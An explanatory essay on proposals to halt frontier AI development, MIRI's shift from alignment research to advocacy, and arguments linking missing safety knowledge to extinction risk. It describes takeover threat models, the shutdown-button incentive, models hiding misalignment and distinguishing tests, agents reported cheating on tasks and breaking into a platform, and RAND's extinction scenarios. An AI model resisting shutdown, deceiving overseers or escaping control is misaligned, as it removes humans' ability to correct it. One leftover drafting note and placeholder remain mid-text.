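# Halting AI development because no one knows how to make it safe

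## What separates a call to halt AI from a call to enforce safety practices?

A halt to artificial intelligence (AI) development would bar every developer from building more capable general AI, with no fixed end date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that did technical safety research for years before turning to policy, advocates a halt, as do campaign groups such as PauseAI. Most other people who want governments to act on AI would let development continue but use licences, audits and penalties to make it more careful. Many people in both camps think that AI more capable than humans could escape human control, possibly causing human extinction, and many in both distrust the race between companies to build it. The camps disagree mainly about whether anyone yet knows how to build such a system safely.

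### How developers make frontier AI, and how they make it safer

Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Ordinary software consists of instructions written by programmers, so when it misbehaves an engineer can in principle find the faulty line and rewrite it. Frontier AI has no such lines for most of what it does. Its developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output falls from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. After enough repetitions the network can translate, answer questions or write code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, stresses that the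 network finds the patterns it relies on without anyone coding them in (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Nobody chose an AI system's individual weights, and nobody can tell from them what the system will do in a new situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a proposal from MIRI's governance team, points out that this limits safety work, because engineers cannot set a goal by editing the weights by hand. They can only train the system, look at how it behaves, and train it again. Nate Soares of MIRI, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, called such systems "grown rather than crafted".

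Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on the problem at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, described it to TIME in 2024 as "making the machines do what we want". Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary a little, and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to its own position, includes economic and military capacities as well as scientific ones, which makes it clearer why MIRI expects such a system to be able to overpower people.

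Developers do have methods for making their present systems safer. The main ones are:

- Testing for dangerous capabilities: before release, the developer or an outside body checks whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.
- Safeguards: extra training and filters that lead a model to refuse harmful requests or that block its harmful answers.
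- Security: protection of the weights against theft, including staged break-ins to find the weak points.
- Monitoring: keeping watch on what a model does and what people do with it, and reporting incidents.
- Published safety frameworks: documents in which a company describes how it plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

All of these have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be once it is in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Users can still sometimes get harmful material out of a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Layering several safeguards helps, but whether it helps enough depends on the system and on how bad a failure would be.

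### Two gaps, and a test that tells them apart

AI can remain dangerous even when safety practices exist, for two different reasons. An adoption gap exists when people know adequate safety practices but developers don't apply them, or apply them unevenly. A knowledge gap exists when no known technique would make a given AI system acceptably safe, however carefully developers applied it. For example, a hospital has an adoption gap if its surgeons skip handwashing, and stricter hygiene enforcement could fix that. The same enforcement would not cure patients with a disease nobody knows how to treat, which is a knowledge gap.

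The two calls differ on whether the risk would be acceptable if every developer followed every known safety practice. A call for enforcement is based on the view that it would, and that the problem is developers not following those practices. People who call for a halt think the risk would still be too high, so better conduct alone could not fix the problem.

How much enforcement can reduce the risk depends on how well the safety practices work, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a planned system carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if its developers use no safety practices, and that full compliance would lower the risk to 3%. Enforcement could then remove most of the risk. If full compliance would lower it only to 25%, five-sixths of the original risk would remain even with perfect enforcement.

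Real developers fall somewhere between no compliance and full compliance, so the useful sum starts from where they are:

risk today = (risk today − risk under full compliance) + risk under full compliance

The bracketed term is the risk that enforcement can still remove. The last term is the risk that remains unless somebody learns something new or nobody builds the system. If developers now achieve half of the reduction that full compliance would bring, the risk today is 16.5% in the first case and 27.5% in the second. Enforcement could remove another 13.5 points in the first case but only 2.5 in the second. The same law, with the same inspectors and budget, would be a large success in the first case and close to useless in the second, even though the companies' behaviour might look identical from outside.

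Nobody has measured these quantities for a superintelligence, since none exists. The closest available figures are personal estimates. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in a world with strong international cooperation and at 75% in one where almost nobody makes an effort. The gap suggests that conduct matters a great deal, but it doesn't settle the full-compliance test, because the plans differ in political will and in the time available for safety work as well as in how carefully developers behave. Some of the gap may come from extra time to find out things that nobody knows now.

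The test also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about that. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and they note that societies take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. By that standard, the 3% risk in the favourable case would also be too high. Someone could think highly of existing safety practices and still conclude that they are inadequate when the danger is human extinction.

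Uncertainty alone can have a similar effect. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, called for a pause and put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving did not claim that the figure was precise, and used it to convey that the most basic disputes about AI's future and safety are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course. This argument differs from the claim that all known techniques will fail. It resembles the position of someone in the invented example who cannot tell whether the risk under full compliance is 3% or 25%. If the two seem equally likely, the expected risk under full compliance is 14%, and stricter enforcement would not help anyone find out which figure is right.

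A knowledge gap may not be permanent. According to the 2024 TIME profile, Irving thought alignment was solvable but worried that researchers would solve it too slowly. But PauseAI (2024) acknowledges in its main policy proposal that the problem may have no solution, in which case the group would never permit anyone to train such systems.

### What each diagnosis asks of governments

On most accounts, both gaps exist at once. Bengio and colleagues write that scientists poorly understand the inner workings of models, and that companies have reasons to keep important information to themselves and feel pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Each gap also makes the other worse. A company in a hurry has less time for the research that would narrow the knowledge gap, and a company can more easily call its own precautions adequate when nobody can say which precautions would be sufficient.

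Both diagnoses also imply a need for government action, which is one reason outsiders take them for a single position. If the problem is adoption, a company that spends months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and a law can require both to test. Karpf (2026) makes a similar argument from outside the industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf blames an unrestrained commercial race among a few companies, doubts that they should police themselves, and looks to regulation to change what the market rewards. If the problem is knowledge, the danger remains when a single developer or country stops, because others can continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

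People who call for enforcement want governments to make developers follow stated safety practices, through law, licences, audits or penalties, while development continues. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, sets out a detailed version modelled on aircraft regulation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block the release of a model that failed. Companies would have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly. Anthropic's summary of its accompanying proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that several American states already require developers to publish their safety practices, and argues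 that publication is no longer enough. This approach assumes that a model can pass the tests and that passing is evidence of safety.

A halt comes with a resumption condition instead, a statement of what has to be true before the stopped activity may start again. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other conditions, a field of alignment research with a record of solving its problems over a period of years. PauseAI wants an international agreement to stop work on frontier systems until there is clear consensus that people can build and govern them safely, according to PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, a 2026 statement from its British branch. The group calls this a pause, as Irving does. Since PAUSEAI_PLACEHOLDER

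[Drafting slip: delete the unfinished sentence above that begins "Since", along with this note. The section continues here.]

Because that pause would have no end date and would bind everyone, it is a halt in the sense used here.

A halt also needs inspectors. They would confirm that nobody is training a forbidden system, whereas inspectors enforcing safety practices check how developers train permitted ones.

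A conditional pause falls between a halt and enforced safety practices. It lets development continue unless a specified danger sign appears or a specified safeguard is missing, whereas a halt stops work until someone shows that it is safe to go on. When nobody can tell whether a system is safe, work therefore continues under a conditional pause but not under a halt.

The two calls can overlap in practice. PauseAI would let an international agency approve new training runs, which resembles licensing, but only if developers can guarantee the system's safety. If no one knows how to make such a system safe, no applicant can meet that standard, and the licensing requirement works as a halt. For the same reason, the full-compliance test has to exclude not building the system from its list of safety practices, since that would prevent every danger the system poses.

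Calls to halt AI and calls to enforce safety practices both depend heavily on whether AI can be made safe. "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values", write Scher and colleagues, who include regulators and international standards bodies in that claim. A regulator cannot require a method that does not exist. Amodei wrote of AI's risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Amodei wants legislation to slow the frontier down, with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejects a general stop as infeasible and undesirable. The reasons include the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and the belief that safe AI is possible. Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop", but this promise covers only Anthropic and does not endorse a worldwide halt.

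People can favour a halt without relying on the claim that no one knows how to make the next AI systems safe. Scher and colleagues expect some support from people who worry more about mass unemployment, war or the misuse of AI.

### Which systems the premise is about

The premise usually concerns future superintelligence, and much of the disagreement comes from reading it as a claim about today's products. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. They do not claim that current chatbots will kill their users. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it, but that relevant abilities, such as working autonomously, were improving. The MIRI proposal would keep current AI in use, and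 PauseAI exempts systems with a narrow purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

Critics of a halt may reply that current models mostly behave well or that their safeguards improve every year, and advocates may point to a chatbot's false answer. To use such evidence for or against the claim that no one knows how to make much more capable models safe, either side also needs to argue for what will carry over to those models. Scher and colleagues, for example, argue that developers who cannot stop today's models from lying to users are unlikely to manage the harder task of making much more capable ones safe in time.

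The two camps disagree less once they specify which AI systems they mean. Amodei applies the aircraft comparison to "the current stage of the exponential" and accepts that later systems may be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and may call for more aggressive measures. An advocate of a halt could agree that aviation-style rules suit the models of 2026 and still object to relying on such rules to develop superintelligence.

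But the rules cannot wait for superintelligence to arrive. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system, so they would set a low limit to stop well short of that scale. In 2024, PauseAI drew its line at systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and newer products have long since surpassed. A halt justified by fear of future machines would therefore restrict the successors of ordinary commercial products, and it would hurt companies and customers long before anyone could check whether the fear was right.

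## Why did MIRI turn from technical research to advocating a halt?

For most of its history, MIRI tried to work out how to make AI safe. Its leaders began to advocate a halt in 2023. By then they no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had made them think governments might act. Their case came more from disappointment with research, including their own, than from complaints about how AI companies behave.

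### Research on alignment, 2000 to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI says they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption after looking into it, and around 2003 the institute began working on the problem researchers now call alignment. According to MIRI's history page, Yudkowsky then built an audience for the problem with blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI, which led to the discussion site LessWrong. The institute took its present name in 2013.

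From that year its main research was in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that is separate from the world it reasons about and has unlimited time to calculate. A real AI would be part of that world, people could copy or alter it, and it would have to act before it had finished calculating. MIRI's researchers looked for theories that would hold under those conditions. They asked, for example, what probability a machine should give to a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted, and how it could trust a more capable successor whose reasoning it could not follow.

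Another of their problems concerned a shutdown button. Suppose an AI earns points for finishing a task, and its designers add a button that turns it off. The AI will earn fewer points if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent that. The designers could award points for shutting down as well, but if they award too many, the AI has a reason to make someone press the button. In a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors examined ways of balancing the rewards exactly and found none that met all their requirements. For instance, an AI indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working.

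MIRI's choice of mathematics reflected its view about what kind of AI people could make safe. On an old fundraising page, MIRI said it would rather have an equation defining general intelligence than impressive code that people poorly understood. AI companies instead trained ever larger neural networks, so much of MIRI's theory had no obvious application to the systems they were building.

By 2017 MIRI's leaders thought that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they shifted their main effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research. They did not publish their results by default, because they feared helping others build superintelligence faster. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the staff was at its largest. That December Soares announced that this research had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their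 main work.

So little of the programme is public that outsiders can't tell whether the approach was poor or the problem too hard. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one MIRI employee, giving a personal view, considered agent foundations a clear success for its time because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The employee thought a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

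### The two posts of 2022

MIRI then cut back its alignment research and looked for other plans, but found none it believed in. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". Two posts in 2022 made this pessimism widely known.

Yudkowsky published the first on 1 April, with a title announcing MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and would not survive, and proposed that people try to fail with more dignity by doing things that made survival slightly more likely. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%. People who expected to fail would therefore still have a reason to work carefully, and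 no excuse for reckless schemes that lowered the odds. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, some readers were unsure how literally to take it.

The second post, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", appeared in June and gave more than forty reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. A central reason was that engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but the first serious failure with a system able to overpower humanity would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky also wrote that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. So in mid-2022 Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, already held a bleak version of the knowledge-gap premise, but he did not conclude that governments should stop AI development, because that did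 not seem possible.

### The TIME article

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, then published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and he responded in TIME magazine with "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

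The article called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track sales of advanced chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Yudkowsky went further and wrote that preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares could also imagine supporting air strikes, in his case on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing superintelligence.

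The article reached far more people than MIRI's research ever had. In MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, Stewart recalled that it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI's leaders were surprised by how many people without a technical background reacted to the danger in a way the leaders considered reasonable.

### The two estimates that moved

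Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since 2023, explained the change of course in the January 2024 strategy update. MIRI had long recognized how hard it would be to get governments to agree on a halt and enforce it, so it had put more hope in a technical solution, even though research had made little progress. That order reversed as MIRI became less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about political action.

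The first estimate depended on how much researchers still had to learn and how long they had to learn it. Bourgon wrote that the field understood vastly less than smarter-than-human systems would probably require, and that most researchers were working on questions beside the central difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. In a written statement for a US Senate forum in December 2023, Bourgon called alignment solvable in principle but said it might take generations of research. Yet when MIRI polled most of its own researchers that autumn, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, and one person said 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than they expected, which made it seem more likely that dangerous AI would need few further inventions. Having less time could lower hope in research even if the research itself was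 going no worse than before.

The evidence for the second estimate came from public events. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, had spoken publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the Senate forum by asking the sixteen guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was. These events showed that powerful people would listen, which MIRI had not expected. They were weaker evidence that any government would stop a profitable industry, and Bourgon claimed only "a glimmer of hope".

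MIRI put no numbers on either estimate. Bourgon described policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us" but thought that every other known plan had even less chance. MIRI could therefore prefer working for a halt without believing that one was likely. Bourgon added that early work could also help later, because a serious AI disaster that people survived might make governments want policies that someone had already prepared.

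The update set three objectives. The first was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain the danger candidly to a broad audience, mainly to help bring about that agreement. The third was to continue some research, including alignment research, though MIRI expected this to be a lower priority than the other two. If governments were unwilling to halt development, MIRI would ask them to build an off switch, the legal and technical ability to stop quickly later.

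MIRI set two conditions for ending a halt. Humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, must have "drastically changed", and people must be able to keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. The second condition covers the case where somebody has found out how to build superintelligence safely but a careless developer could still build it unsafely. MIRI gave no test for either condition, and Bourgon conceded in a note that regulators might struggle to recognise when it was safe to go on. MIRI now says more simply on its website that AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. This is a stricter condition, because knowledge could change drastically and still leave the problem unsolved. MIRI has not asked for a permanent ban, and Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

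### Objections from inside and outside

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, dissented in the update's notes. Thiergart agreed that public communication and policy work could help in the short term but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term. Thiergart wanted MIRI to hire more people for experiments and to work on safety standards, including the unsolved question of how regulators could measure whether an AI system is safe. In Thiergart's view, scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the laboratories lacked strong technical arguments, and MIRI was unusually well placed to supply them. Thiergart also expected more from persuading laboratories and building scientific agreement than from major regulation within one to three years.

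This disagreement is directly relevant to the difference between a halt and enforcement. Regulators need standards and measurements to enforce good practice, and Thiergart thought researchers could make useful progress on them quickly. The majority at MIRI did not deny that such work was worthwhile, but doubted that any technical work would produce results soon enough unless governments first gave the field more time.

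Readers of the update on LessWrong also objected that MIRI had given up too early. One pointed out that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them with nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, until Einstein showed that physics could do without it. On this view, progress may be slow only because everyone has started from the same mistaken concepts, and a breakthrough could come suddenly. The argument makes MIRI's failure weaker evidence that the problem is hopeless, but nobody can plan on a breakthrough arriving before a dangerous system does.

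Another commenter thought the decision had demoralised young people who might otherwise have worked on alignment. A reader who had also found the news demoralising replied that people should do what they believe will work, and not pretend to believe in a plan so that others will try it. Neither offered evidence on how many researchers had left the field or stayed away from it.

A third worry was that if MIRI told politicians that alignment was extremely hard and researchers then appeared to make progress, real or not, the public might stop listening to MIRI and to other groups that wanted a pause. A commenter who had argued for a similar shift in strategy as early as 2011 suspected MIRI of overconfidence about how hard alignment is. The commenter still put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50% and thought that was ample reason for something like a pause.

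MIRI's side answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and lose influence if it turns out to be wrong. One staff member was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and admitted that without this premise they would be much less eager for government intervention. The same person argued that politicians do not need to accept MIRI's full pessimism. It is easier for politicians to check that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it than to check that a solution is generations away. These more modest claims still support caution, but they leave more room to conclude that tighter rules and more research would be enough.

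### "Shut it down"

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said more bluntly that May that MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, wanted to avoid the usual methods of political persuasion. Politicians make laws by compromise, and MIRI feared that compromise would weaken a law meant to prevent extinction until it no longer worked. Duleba thought politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they came to believe that building misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

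Several people had advised MIRI to sound more moderate. Duleba replied that many other groups already did, and that some people at those groups agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. MIRI would address politicians and their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and try to reach voters. It would leave protests to others, and it wanted spokespeople besides Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited.

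Such candour fits the premise that no one knows how to make AI safe. Someone who wants companies to test more carefully can accept part of a bill and push for the rest later, but to someone who thinks no known practice would be enough, a partial bill may even do harm by giving voters the impression that the government has dealt with the danger. MIRI's candour may lose it the support of people who favour partial measures, and Duleba accepted that some might discount or exclude it in the short term.

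In spring 2024 MIRI also started a Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could control AI development in practice. It began with two researchers, Thiergart and Peter Barnett. Much of its early work resembled what Thiergart had asked for in the dissent. The team examined the weaknesses of companies' safety frameworks, looked for better standards, advised public bodies and took part in working groups for a European code of practice on AI. It soon shifted its emphasis towards a halt. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four possible paths for the world and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except an off switch followed by a halt. Later that year the team published the draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues.

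### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that any superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's would kill everyone. MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list and that interviews with the authors drew millions of views. Its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned.

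The wide range of supporters suggests that concern about superintelligence does not follow party lines. But sales and endorsements are weak evidence that the argument is right, and MIRI acknowledged that journalists' reactions were polarised. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI said it was not yet clear how much action would follow.

Clara Collier argued in *Asterisk* magazine that MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same even though AI technology turned out to be completely different from what Yudkowsky had expected. In 2008 he was sceptical of neural networks and expected programmers to write advanced AI by hand. Collier added that the change might even count against MIRI, because developers train today's systems on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Readers raised this criticism in the discussion of MIRI's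 fundraiser.

Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that MIRI's case had never depended on the type of AI. Sabien said Yudkowsky thought that any system powerful enough to transform the world would be very hard to align, even if engineers fully understood it, and that systems nobody understands are harder still. Sabien compared the argument to predicting that a strong chess program will beat a human without knowing what moves it will make. A critic of MIRI's communications strategy had already objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that people who can predict an outcome can usually predict something about the path to it, as climate scientists do when they forecast 2040 as well as 2100.

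Sabien's reply shows that Yudkowsky's mistake about neural networks does not refute the argument. It also implies that if MIRI would have reached the same conclusion about hand-written programs, the success of neural networks could not have supported the argument much. Sabien did cite a different kind of evidence, saying that current models deceive, hack and pick up unintended drives, as MIRI had warned for years.

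### MIRI in 2026

The new strategy has brought in more money than MIRI's leaders expected. At the end of 2024, MIRI did not know how many of the people who had funded alignment research would also fund campaigning. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and entered that December with enough funds for roughly 15 months, according to its newsletter (MIRI, 2025). Its first fundraiser in six years then raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Of about 350 donors, 195 were new, but the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the funds raised. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records two larger gifts that followed, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled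 MIRI's reserves.

At the start of the year MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and planned to hire more. The governance team had recruited Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, and Robi Rahman, a data scientist. Rahman also announced an eight-week research fellowship with the team for early 2026. MIRI's median budget for the year was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for running the organisation. The research figure includes most of MIRI's governance work, so it does not measure spending on alignment.

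By mid-2026 MIRI was running AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs, privacy and other subjects as well as extinction, hoping to reach people who don't yet worry about it. A workshop at a major machine-learning conference accepted six papers from MIRI's governance team. In *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, MIRI called for the United States to lead a global halt. *MIRI Newsletter 125* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Senator Bernie Sanders on superintelligence. In April Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat from AI and the need for international cooperation.

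Events in the second half of the year drew more attention to the subject than MIRI's own publicity could have. In July a group of about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gioino reports that Soares had advised Coxon to consider organising colleagues instead of resigning, and was later glad that Coxon had ignored the advice. Soares also found some hope in the Hugging Face attack because it had publicly illustrated parts of MIRI's argument without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

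Greater attention has not made MIRI's leaders optimistic. In October Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left, but denied that this was inevitable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published in September, described a summer in which groups of AI agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. MIRI also published memos for policymakers during the year, including ones on China's willingness to discuss AI governance and on AI agents that could keep themselves running without people.

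### What remains of the technical research

MIRI still does some alignment research, which it described in December 2025 as a small amount of in-house work, and it has sponsored some projects elsewhere. But it no longer has its agent-foundations group, which carried on its best-known line of research. MIRI (2024) announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it was parting with the group, after considering whether to give it a new focus or host it as an independent project with separate funds.

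The decision puzzled some supporters of a halt. One of them asked why MIRI would not support people looking for the missing knowledge, if the purpose of stopping is to gain time to find it. Another argued that MIRI should try to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, since a year's delay achieves little if nobody learns anything. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations in particular to keep funding it, but that MIRI remained open to other alignment projects. The staff member was nonetheless glad that the work on agent foundations existed.

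According to a note in the 2024 strategy update, MIRI's two most prominent figures, Soares and Yudkowsky, both thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to enhance human thinking. This partly explains MIRI's turn to advocating a halt. On this view, a halt would give time for that work, so it would matter a great deal even if today's alignment researchers used it badly. Others at MIRI had more hope in present-day research.

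One commenter who at first opposed the split came to think that the agent-foundations researchers would do better in an organisation that believed in their work. Several former MIRI members then applied for funding through a new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network, but the network received relatively little, and it still seemed that they would have to seek funding individually.

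## Does "nobody knows how to make it safe" imply "stop building it"?

Not knowing how to make a technology safe doesn't by itself imply that people should stop building it. Nineteenth-century engineers built steam boilers for decades without knowing how to stop them bursting, and they learned largely from the explosions. An advocate of a ban on AI development also has to argue that AI's failures would be far worse than a burst boiler, that nobody could learn from them, and that a ban would do more good than the alternatives.

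Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, set out these extra steps for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their subject is the safety case, a structured argument that a system such as an aircraft is safe enough to use, and they chose the book as a hard test of their method. They break its central prediction into four claims, all of which have to be true:

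1. Superintelligence is reachable with current techniques. More computing power and data keep making AI more capable, and no barrier will stop this first.
2. It would be unaligned. Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals of a trained system, almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power, and it could kill people through mere indifference.
3. It would overpower human oversight, by escaping containment and gaining a decisive advantage over humanity.
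4. The first lethal failure would be final. Nobody can try again after extinction, and the system would hide its misalignment until people had already lost control.

These claims add up to a prediction, and a policy needs more. Barrett and colleagues point out that the case for a treaty needs two further claims:

5. An international treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe.
6. Governments need to enact it now.

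In their judgement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these last two "far less fully".

The claim that nobody knows how to make AI safe appears only in the second step. Because the first four steps must all hold, moderate doubts about each can greatly lower the overall probability. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of catastrophe by this route at about 41%. To reach 96%, they would need to be 99% sure of each step. But even at 56% each, the result is about 10%, which MIRI's governance team considers far too high.

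### From missing knowledge to catastrophe

Barrett and colleagues accept that AI has become more capable as developers have used more computing power and data, but they question whether this will continue until superintelligence. MIRI does not claim to know when superintelligence would arrive, and Bensinger and colleagues say only that they would be uncomfortable ruling out superhuman AI soon. In a discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a commenter objected that people are unlikely to build superintelligence in any given decade. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the decade, but it is much weaker after several years in which AI has gone from barely holding a conversation to solving research problems.

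A more basic objection to the second claim is that not knowing how to make AI safe is not evidence that AI built without such a method would be deadly. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a newborn will grow up kind, yet most people never do anything terrible.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would go wrong by default. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts. They argue that a child inherits human nature, but training could give an AI any of a vast range of goals, most of which would include no particular concern for people. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help it achieve nearly any of those goals.

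So the reply depends on a theory about what training produces, and ignorance alone would not support it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) challenges one of the theory's main supports, an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having children, and humans ended up wanting ice cream and inventing contraception. Kraus points out that no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to check on it, or ran clever tests. Barrett and colleagues note that experiments have shown trained systems pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar settings, but these were narrow systems, and researchers dispute how far the results apply to language models.

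The third claim, that a misaligned superintelligence would win, prompted a study at RAND, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

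The team thought humanity could survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. But a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, if the AI also found a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. In every case the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident.

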